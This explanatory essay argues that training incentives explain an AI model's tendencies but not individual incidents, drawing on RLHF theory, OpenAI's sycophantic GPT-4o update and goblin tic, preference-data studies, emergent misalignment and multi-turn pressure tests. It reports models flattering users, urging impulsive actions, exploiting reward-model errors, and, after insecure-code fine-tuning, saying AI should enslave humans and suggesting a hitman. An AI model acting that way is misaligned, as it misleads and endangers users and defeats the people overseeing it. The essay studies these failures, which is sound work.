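# Why training incentives explain an AI model's tendencies but not its individual incidents

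## What is the difference between explaining a tendency and explaining an incident?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or nearly does. For example, a chatbot might endorse a dangerous plan that the user then carries out, or a software agent might delete files without being asked. Developers who publicly explain such an event often point to training. They might say that the company rewarded answers users liked, so the model learned to flatter people. OpenAI pointed to its training changes after an April 2025 update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, or prone to agree with users and flatter them more than the facts justify (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025).

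An account based on training incentives can correctly explain why a kind of answer became more common without explaining why one person got that answer on a particular evening, when most people who asked much the same thing did not. Explaining that incident may require different evidence.

### From training to a single answer

Vassar College's *Large Language Models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, describes how a language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words and generates text by sampling possible next words. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts.

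Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example from *Hamlet*. If the model gives a high probability to "the" after "to be or not to", the loss function, which measures how bad the prediction was, returns a high value. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make "the" less probable there and "be" more probable. After pretraining, the model continues text well but, as CSET notes, is poor at refusing harmful requests.

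Fine-tuning usually comes next. It often uses the same next-token training on a much smaller set of texts, which developers choose because they show the behaviour they want, such as good replies to questions or problems with the reasoning written out step by step. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a person or a program scores them. The score is the reward signal, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-scored answers more probable. When the scores derive from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. CSET gives the example of a model that complies with a request for hate speech. A human marks the response as bad, and the update makes hate speech less likely in future.

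Each stage of training makes some responses more likely and others less likely, but no stage fixes the answer a particular future user will get.

When that user does write, the software around the model assembles an input, x. It contains the system prompt (instructions that the developer or deployer places before the user's messages), any earlier conversation, and the new message. With the weights held fixed, x determines a probability for every possible first token, then for every second token given the first, and so on. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these:

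p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

The output distribution is the set of these probabilities, one for each answer the model could give. The user sees only one answer, and which one depends on a further step.

That step is normally sampling, a random draw in which more probable tokens come up more often. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* slides list the main methods: always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding), drawing from the whole distribution, or drawing only from the most probable tokens. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but CSET observes that it often makes longer replies repetitive, so many systems sample instead.

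A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. If the model gives token w a raw score s(w), its probability at temperature T is exp(s(w)/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. As Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Text Generation*, a temperature below 1 moves probability towards the frequent tokens, and one above 1 moves it towards the rare ones. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1, the split becomes roughly 99 to 1 at 0.5 and 75 to 25 at 2. The weights are the same in all three cases, so a developer can make an unusual answer more or less common without any training. From here on, p(y|x) means the probabilities after temperature is applied.

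### Forty in a thousand, then 120

In an invented example, a thousand people send a chatbot the same message. They plan to walk across a frozen lake the next morning to save an hour's drive, the weather has been mild for some days, and they ask whether the plan is safe. Most of the replies warn against it, but 40 give harmful reassurance, saying that the ice will very probably hold. The developer then trains the model further, with a reward signal that gives more weight to users' approval, and releases the new version. Another thousand people send the same message, and 120 receive harmful reassurance. One of the 120 walks out, falls through the ice and suffers a lasting injury.

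Suppose also that every conversation begins with this message, under the same system prompt and temperature setting. Then all two thousand people supply the same x. The two groups use models with different weights, but within each group the only thing that differs on the model's side from user to user is the random draw. (Real conversations are never this uniform, which is a large part of why real incidents are harder to explain.) Chance would typically move the first count by about 6 and the second by about 10, so a gap of 80 is far too large to be due to chance, and we can treat 4% and 12% as the true probabilities.

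These percentages describe a tendency, or disposition, which is how probable a kind of behaviour is for a model over a stated range of inputs. Here the range is a single message, and the tendency is the sum of p(y|x) over every answer y that counts as harmful reassurance. For a wider range, one would average that sum across inputs, weighting each input by how often it occurs. The range has to be stated because the probability depends on it. For example, the same model might reassure 12% of the people who ask about the lake in these words and almost nobody who mentions that the ice is cracking.

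An incentive explanation accounts for a model's behaviour by the rewards or data used in training, without reference to the model's internal workings. An example is "The new reward signal favoured agreeable answers, so agreeable answers became more likely." A case-level explanation must show why one particular incident happened when similar conversations ended without harm. The injury on the lake needs a case-level explanation.

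### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no agreed definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, and adopts a working definition that covers both events that caused harm and near misses. Official and semi-official definitions differ mostly over near misses. They are closer, though not identical, on the point that matters here.

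The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm, including injury to health and damage to property (reproduced in Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). If the harm has not happened but plausibly could, the OECD's term is "AI hazard".

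The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports, includes near harms but is stricter about requiring a specific event. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, instruct editors to look for a discrete occurrence or a traceable series of them, and say that a "general risk, trend, or criticism is not enough". Studies that report a pattern without identifiable cases go into a separate category of "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, had already called their definition "eventy" and turned down an article on deepfakes in online relationships because it lacked a specific example.

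Under the EU AI Act, an incident becomes a "serious incident" when it leads to death or another listed harm, and the same goes for a malfunction of the system (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition does not use the word "event", and the Act does not define "incident" by itself. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, acknowledges this gap and gives examples. They include misclassifications and "significant drops in accuracy", which are changes in a rate. Another example, under infringements of fundamental rights, is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic background, which describes a pattern of errors rather than a single one. The European usage therefore includes some tendencies, although a serious incident still requires that actual harm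 or an actual infringement has followed.

Researchers use the word "incident" loosely in the same way. Ezell and colleagues call the GPT-4o update itself an incident, although they describe a general change in the model's manner. The word is more useful here in its narrower sense of a particular event, with a time, a user or target, and an output or action, in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did.

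Under the database's rules, the fall through the ice is an incident if the reply played an important part in it. A study that reported only the rise from 4% to 12% would be an issue. A wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue too, or just a product error, and most of the other 119 fall into this group. If a passer-by had stopped one of those users at the shore, that would be a near harm, because an outside intervention prevented the injury. A second user's fall would be a "variant", a distinct incident with the same system, similar causes and similar harm.

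*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. The answer affects what counts as an explanation. If the incident is the whole episode of the update, with its 120 bad replies, the training change explains most of what anyone would want to know, but it may not if the incident is one person's fall.

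The causal tests in these documents do not establish whether training incentives explain a particular incident. Atherton and McGregor ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. The European Commission asks, in its draft, whether the harm "in its concrete form" would have occurred without the incident or malfunction. Both tests compare what happened with what would have happened without the system's contribution. To explain the fall by incentives, we would instead need to know what would have happened if the chatbot had still been there but had not received the additional training. The reply could easily pass the database's test, because the walk would not have happened without the reassurance, while it remained unclear whether the earlier version of the model would have replied differently.

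### The same "why?" with three different contrasts

The question of why the chatbot flattered the injured user has more than one meaning. A why-question usually includes an unspoken "rather than", and the facts that answer it depend on what comes after those words. Philosophers of explanation call such questions contrastive.

Suppose the questioner is asking why flattery became more frequent after the update. Answering this means comparing two versions of the model on the same message. Their weights differ because of the additional training, so an explanation based on incentives is the right kind.

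A lawyer for the injured user is more likely to be asking why the client got reassurance when the next person got a warning. That question compares two users of the same version. Both users' responses came from the same weights, with the same training history, and a factor that two cases share cannot by itself account for the difference between them. In real deployments there is usually some other difference, such as the phrasing or a long earlier conversation. The example excludes such differences by construction, so only the random draw in generating each response can explain why the two users got different answers.

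One can also ask why the model gave this answer rather than another it could have given to the same message from the same user. The training history seems, if anything, to favor a different answer. Even after the update, the model gave replies without harmful reassurance a probability of 88%, so even if training made harmful reassurance more likely, it left the alternative much more probable. The exact wording is less likely still. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a 90% chance of being picked, has a probability of about 0.00003. People disagree about whether "the draw happened to fall that way" explains such an outcome or only concedes that nothing does.

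Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents in a partly similar way. System factors, such as training data and learning methods, "predispose" an agent to failure and can underlie entire classes of incidents, while contextual factors, such as an ambiguous request or a malicious web page, trigger a particular failure. They admit that the categories overlap, since a reward function is part of the system but also encodes the task. The contrasts differ from this scheme because they classify questions rather than causes. CSET rightly concludes that "Why did the AI do that?" has many answers, because data, training goal, architecture, surrounding software and context all interact. But even an investigator with complete knowledge of all five would have to decide which alternative to compare the behavior with before she could say which of them mattered.

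### What the change from 4% to 12% settles

If only the weights changed, the update tripled the probability of harmful reassurance in reply to this message, which explains why the second thousand users received about 80 more bad replies than the first. It also supports a forecast that the next thousand people to send the message should receive about 120 such replies from the new version, or about 40 if the developer restores the old one. If the developer had also rewritten the system prompt that week, the two percentages would show only that something had made the replies worse. Even if only the weights changed, the percentages don't show which part of the additional training was responsible. To attribute the increase to the reward signal, one would want to see the results of the same training run without it.

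The two rates establish much less about the injured user. They do not explain why she received the reassurance when 880 others did not, or show whether the old version would have warned her. That version also gave harmful reassurance to 40 people in a thousand, and the rates do not show which of the 120 would have received it anyway and which received it because of the update. One can try to estimate the probability that she is in the second group, but this requires further assumptions.

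The reward signal also doesn't explain why she was harmed, because it has no bearing on how thick the ice was. The other 119 people read much the same reply and came to no harm, perhaps because they stayed at home or crossed where the ice was thicker. The reply may not even be why she went out, since people sometimes ask for an opinion after they have made up their minds.

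## How do rewards and training data make a behaviour more common?

In the lake example, further training raised the rate of harmful reassurance from 4% to 12%. For an idealised kind of reinforcement learning, one can calculate how large a reward would cause that increase and how the same reward would change the answers to other messages.

### What a bonus does to the odds

If developers trained for reward alone, the best possible model would be a very repetitive one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that it would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer and never give another. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the version they started with. For each input x, the aim is then to find the new output distribution that makes this quantity as large as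 possible:

average reward − β × KL(p_new, p_old)

Here p_old(y|x) and p_new(y|x) are the probabilities of answer y to input x before and after the training. The average reward is the average of r(x,y), the answer's score, over answers drawn from p_new. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p_new is from p_old. It is the average of log(p_new(y|x)/p_old(y|x)), also over answers drawn from p_new. The positive number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a small β allows the reward to change the model a great deal.

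The distribution that maximises this quantity is

p_new(y|x) = p_old(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of p_old(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers. Its only job is to make the new probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Call the right-hand side p*. Writing out the definition of KL and rearranging turns the quantity above into β log Z(x) − β × KL(p_new, p*). The first term does not depend on p_new. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is p_new = p*.

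Now suppose that the new reward signal adds the same bonus, δ, to every flattering answer and nothing to any other answer. Let P_old and P_new be the total probability of flattering answers before and after. Adding up the formula over the flattering answers gives P_new = P_old × exp(δ/β)/Z, and adding it up over the rest gives 1 − P_new = (1 − P_old)/Z. Dividing the one by the other removes Z:

P_new/(1 − P_new) = exp(δ/β) × P_old/(1 − P_old)

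The bonus multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(δ/β). If we count harmful reassurance as the flattery in the lake example, its odds went from 4 against 96 to 12 against 88. That is a factor of about 3.27, which takes a bonus of about 1.19β. The same bonus has quite different effects on messages where the old model flattered less or more:

| Rate before | Rate after | Extra flattering answers per thousand | New rate divided by old |
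|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 1.6% | 11 | 3.2 |
| 4% | 12% | 80 | 3.0 |
| 40% | about 69% | 286 | 1.7 |

The update tripled flattery for the lake message, but not for a message that already drew flattery 40% of the time. The excess fraction, which is the share of the new rate that exceeds the old one, also differs (about two thirds at 4% and two fifths at 40%). An average over all messages can therefore be correct but a poor guide to any one of them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a more general version, in which the size of the shift is proportional to P_old × (1 − P_old), among other factors. The shift is therefore small where the old model almost never agreed with a user's mistake.

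The bonus also doesn't change how likely the flattering answers are relative to one another. In the lake example, it multiplies the probability of each of them by 3 and the probability of every other answer by about 0.92. If one reassuring reply was twice as likely as another before the update, it is still twice as likely afterwards. A uniform bonus therefore explains why reassurance becomes more common, but not which reassuring reply a user gets.

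Real rewards are rarely uniform. Shapira and colleagues show that agreement becomes more common on a given prompt exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than correcting ones, with both averages taken under the old model. When the reward is weak compared with β, it is enough to compare the two groups' average rewards. When it is strong, rare agreeing answers with very high rewards can make agreement more common even if correcting answers have a higher average reward.

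The formula describes the result of perfect training, which actual training doesn't achieve. Shapira and colleagues assume an exact optimum and a reward model fitted to unlimited data, and they acknowledge that limits on data, model capacity and computing power could change the predicted effects. Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no setting of the weights that produces the ideal distribution. They also point out that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and that a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. The formula also describes the model at the temperature used in training, but a deployer may choose a different one.

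I think the simplification that matters most for explaining incidents is that the formula handles each input separately, so rewarding answers to one message has no effect on the answers to another. A real model uses the same weights to answer every message, so a reward for its answers to one message can also change how it responds to others.

### The goblins

This happened at OpenAI with a harmless habit. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company looked for the source, and it gives rates because mentions of goblins are easy to count.

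In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

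The creatures appeared even more often with GPT-5.4, and another internal analysis showed that they were concentrated in responses that used one personality setting. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and the "Nerdy" option came with a system prompt that called for an enthusiastic mentor who used language playfully. By OpenAI's count, this option produced 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many of these mentions as a response in any other setting (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

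That ratio could have causes other than the reward. A prompt that calls for playful language will probably produce some mentions of goblins by itself, and OpenAI says the prompt partly explained the quirk. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk about fantasy games more than other users do. OpenAI got better evidence about the reward from a comparison within training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher, with a positive difference in 76.2% of the audited datasets. In the terms used above, creature words usually had a positive δ. The percentage measures how widespread the bonus was but not how large, so one can't use it to calculate how much the rate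 should have risen.

OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. The company therefore tracked these mentions during training, both with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion without it. The idealised formula cannot account for this, because inputs without the prompt received no Nerdy reward.

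OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have strengthened the tic. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain the tic, so it becomes more common in the model's output. The company then uses some of that output for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the next model to copy the tic. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

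The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, the company added an instruction to the developer prompt to address this.

OpenAI counted the words, located the cluster, compared the reward scores and observed a parallel rise with and without the Nerdy prompt. From these measurements it inferred that the Nerdy reward caused the wider rise, writing that the evidence "suggests" transfer. I find the inference convincing, because the reward comparison holds the task constant and the rise without the prompt kept pace with the rise under it. But OpenAI does not report repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, which would test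 the inference directly. The feedback loop is less certain, since finding goblins in the fine-tuning data doesn't establish how many later goblins they produced. The drop in GPT-5.4's goblins after the personality was retired is also weak evidence of the reward's effect, because retiring Nerdy removed its system prompt too, which would have made goblins rarer even if the reward had played no part.

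### The GPT-4o update

Flattery is harder to count than mentions of goblins, and it is more likely to hurt someone. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update described in the previous section over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company changed the system prompt in response on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

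Within days, OpenAI published a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had skewed towards overly supportive but disingenuous responses as a result. On 2 May, OpenAI gave a longer account that described the training in more detail, but it was less certain about the cause. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

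Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In its longer account, OpenAI gives an "early assessment" that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. It says only that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

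The formula helps show how changes that look tolerable separately could cause trouble together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weakening the primary signal removes a penalty on flattery worth 0.5β, while the thumbs signal adds a bonus of 0.69β. On a message where the old rate was 4%, the weaker penalty alone would raise it to about 6.4%, and the new bonus alone to about 7.7%. Together they would raise it to 12%. That is a rise of 8 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the two separate rises added together, because the factors multiply the odds. The rate would have been lower without the thumbs signal, but it would be misleading to say simply that this signal caused the flattery.

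OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test sets, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and the deployment process included no evaluation that tracked it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it calls wrong. Those signals were a poor check because, if users tend to approve of agreeable answers, a test of whether they like the model will favour the same answers as the thumbs reward did.

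Neither statement gives a rate of sycophancy before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it rose. The company also reports no training run that left out only the thumbs signal. The explanation is plausible and comes from people with access to the training, but the evidence is much less complete than in the goblin case.

### Do people prefer agreement?

The account of the GPT-4o update depends on human feedback rewarding agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that it does. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had collected for training assistants, in which people had marked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 labelled the pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. The researchers then fitted a statistical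 model that used these labels to predict people's choices, and it was right for about 71% of the pairs that were not used to fit it.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people would prefer, although it was not always the top one. The effects were modest, with any single feature changing the chance that people would prefer an answer by up to about 6 percentage points. The data also favoured truthful answers. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The evidence in 2023 therefore supported the view that training encouraged agreement with users, but as one of several influences on a model's behaviour.

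More recently, Shapira and colleagues tested how reward models score answers when the user is wrong. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken opinion to each, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, so they favoured correction on most prompts.

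They next tested whether this difference in scores predicts behaviour. For each prompt, they sampled several answers from a model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest (best-of-N). As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where endorsement had the higher average score and fell on the others. The theory had predicted both results, but best-of-N selects among finished answers and does not change the model's weights.

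Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question whether "people reward flattery" is a good summary of the data. They point out that agreeing with a user is often right, and they use "sycophancy" only for agreement where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They had an AI grader score how far answers in three datasets of human preferences validated the user. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (the Anthropic dataset from which the 2023 pairs came), 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena (where members of the public compare answers from different models) and 1.5 points in Community Alignment (which has annotators from five countries). In all three datasets, the two answers were most often tied on agreeableness.

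Much of this margin came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as correct factual claims. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. So whether human feedback rewards flattery depends on who gives the feedback and what they are judging.

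The Chatbot Arena figure may be the most relevant to the GPT-4o update, since people there vote on answers to their own messages, much as ChatGPT users do with the thumbs buttons. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback is more sycophantic when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer, because a rater who shares the mistake will prefer to see it confirmed. They did not test this, and OpenAI did not report in either of its statements how often its thumbs data favoured wrong but agreeable answers. A model can also learn to be sycophantic from a dataset that contains little flattery. If most users in the dataset are right, answers that agree with them will usually be rewarded for being correct, but the model may still learn to agree with users in general, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest.

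Unlike these comparisons of preferences, an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model on one reward and then on another, with AI judges in place of human raters. The researchers selected 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, a language model wrote one scoring guide that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The instructions for writing the guides never mentioned sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

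They then used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps each, with a judge that scored the answers by one of the guides. Models trained with the emphasising guides agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, against 36.93% with the opposite guides and 37.89% with a neutral judge. The gap between the emphasising and opposite guides grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at the end. By then, the model trained with the emphasising guide agreed inappropriately more often in all 20 pairs, and the gap was widest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

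This experiment comes closer than either of OpenAI's accounts to isolating a reward as the cause, because the researchers changed the scoring guide and left the rest of the training alone. It also shows how small such an effect can be. The researchers had picked the values to bring out the effect, and when they tried 20 random values, the gaps went in both directions. The result shows that a reward can increase inappropriate agreement without anyone intending it. But it covers only one small model and one training algorithm, so we can't tell from it how much of the sycophancy in a commercial chatbot arose this way.

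### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Incentive explanations can also be based on the examples in the training data, without any reward signal. The best-known case is probably emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and his collaborators first reported it in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) restates and extends the main results.

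"Emergent Misalignment" describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each, a user asked for help with code, and the answer consisted only of code with a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. But it also gave alarming answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband consider hiring a hitman. On a selected set of eight questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning roughly that another model judged them harmful, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

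Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. The researchers trained one set of models in much the same way on secure code, another to comply with harmful requests, and a third on the same insecure code but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. None of these models showed similar misbehaviour. The third control is the most informative because only the request differed. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent in the examples matters, not just their content. "Insecure code in the training data" is therefore a wrong, or at least incomplete, explanation of the misbehaviour.

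The form of the examples also seems to matter. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the ones most related to the internal features that drive emergent misalignment, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic pairs of instructions and responses with the same content did. On this evidence, a developer who found villainous fiction in the training data after an incident would not have found the cause.

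Fine-tuning a model on code can change its advice about marriage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model without fine-tuning produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. If this is right, the data made the behaviour more common by strengthening something already present in the model. Incentives alone don't explain why the behaviour spread from one subject to another, so the incentive explanation needs an account like this one.

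The 20% figure depends heavily on the eight questions, which Betley and colleagues chose themselves, and on how they asked them. Misaligned answers became more frequent when they required the answers in the format of a Python string, which is closer to the training examples. They also trained models on number sequences from a model that they had instructed to be evil, and misalignment was strongest when the questions had the same structure as the training data.

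A question that could draw a misaligned answer did not do so every time. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 1, and about four in five answers across the eight questions were not misaligned. The model had the same weights, and had been trained on the same 6,000 coding examples, when it recommended a hitman as when it gave an ordinary reply.

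## Why does one conversation end in harm when most do not?

Users of the same model version share its training, so something else must explain why one came to harm and the rest did not. Real users word their questions differently, bring different histories to the conversation, and do different things with the answers. Some also reach a malfunctioning server. Researchers and developers have measured many of these differences, and several are larger than the 8-point rise that followed the update in the lake example.

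### The wording of the request

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports how five multimodal models, which take images as well as text, responded when a user pressed them towards a wrong answer. When the pressure came in a single message, pressure phrased as a statement produced a sycophantic answer 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 45.1% for appeals to authority and 39.8% for social pressure. Two users who want the same mistake confirmed can therefore have quite different chances of success, depending on how they press the model.

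Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a wider gap between users who seemed open to disagreement and users who did not. Across 14 models, the models agreed inappropriately on 14.0% of prompts that signalled high openness and 34.2% of prompts that signalled low openness. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions they had already shown they could answer. The models changed more answers when users repeated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when users stated it once.

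### The length and drift of the conversation

A user who dislikes the first answer can keep pushing. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, simulated this with a second language model that played a persistent, mistaken user for up to 25 turns and adapted each message to the last reply. They used 100 questions based on false beliefs, such as the idea that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weight, and 100 based on stereotypes. The tested model "collapsed" if it stated the belief or stereotype as a general truth.

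| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

In 2% to 8% of the questions included in the false-belief figures, the model's first answer already failed to state the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own results deserve some caution.

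These rates are cumulative, so they can rise as a conversation gets longer even if no turn is riskier than the one before. If every block of five turns had carried the same risk as the first, GPT-5.6 Terra would have collapsed on about 76% of the false-belief questions by turn 25, and Claude Sonnet 5 on about 93%. Both collapsed on fewer, so these totals are no evidence that the models weakened as the conversations went on. They don't rule it out either, because the questions on which a model was weakest would have dropped out early. On the stereotype questions, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Terra never collapsed in the first five turns but had collapsed on 10% by the tenth, so a five-turn test would have missed the problem.

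What the user says during the conversation also matters. When Tang and colleagues replaced the adaptive user with a fixed script, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the false-belief questions within five turns, compared with 50% under the full method. The model's position weakened after 44.3% of the turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 20.0% for fallacious appeals to logic and 21.6% for plain pushback. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and it may have used emotional appeals when the model was already wavering. Temperature made little difference. At four settings, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on between 91% and 93% of the questions by turn 25, although its phrasing varied.

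On questions of opinion, models often start neutral and drift towards the user's view. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked 289 simulated conversations over five turns. The model kept the same verdict throughout in only 31.5% of them. In 44.0%, it didn't share the user's view at first but endorsed it by the end. Repeated pressure doesn't always increase sycophancy, though. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, the rate of sycophancy in Grok-4.2-Reasoning's chain of reasoning fell from 37% under a single message to 11% over several turns.

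OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. Its example is a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. This is a stronger claim than that long conversations give a model more chances to fail, since it means the same message may get a worse answer late in a conversation than early on. OpenAI gave no failure rates with this claim.

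OpenAI has since reported that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. But OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a further 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, so there was still room to improve. Both figures come from the company's internal tests, the second on cases chosen to be difficult, so neither measures how often the model fails for ordinary users.

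A conversation's length may have little effect by itself on whether it ends in harm. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a long, unrelated conversation about mathematics, science and coding before their prompts, inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 percentage points. An investigator who knows only that a conversation was long still needs to read it to find out what went wrong.

### Stored memory

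Many chatbots carry information from one conversation to the next, often as a short profile of the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile directly before each prompt. When the profile matched the simulated user, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points. It rose in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

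*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied real users rather than invented ones. Thirty-eight people used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. Five models then answered requests for personal advice with and without this history. Memory profiles built from the history were associated with increases in overly agreeable answers of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The profiles had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout, but the conversations themselves made it 25% more agreeable.

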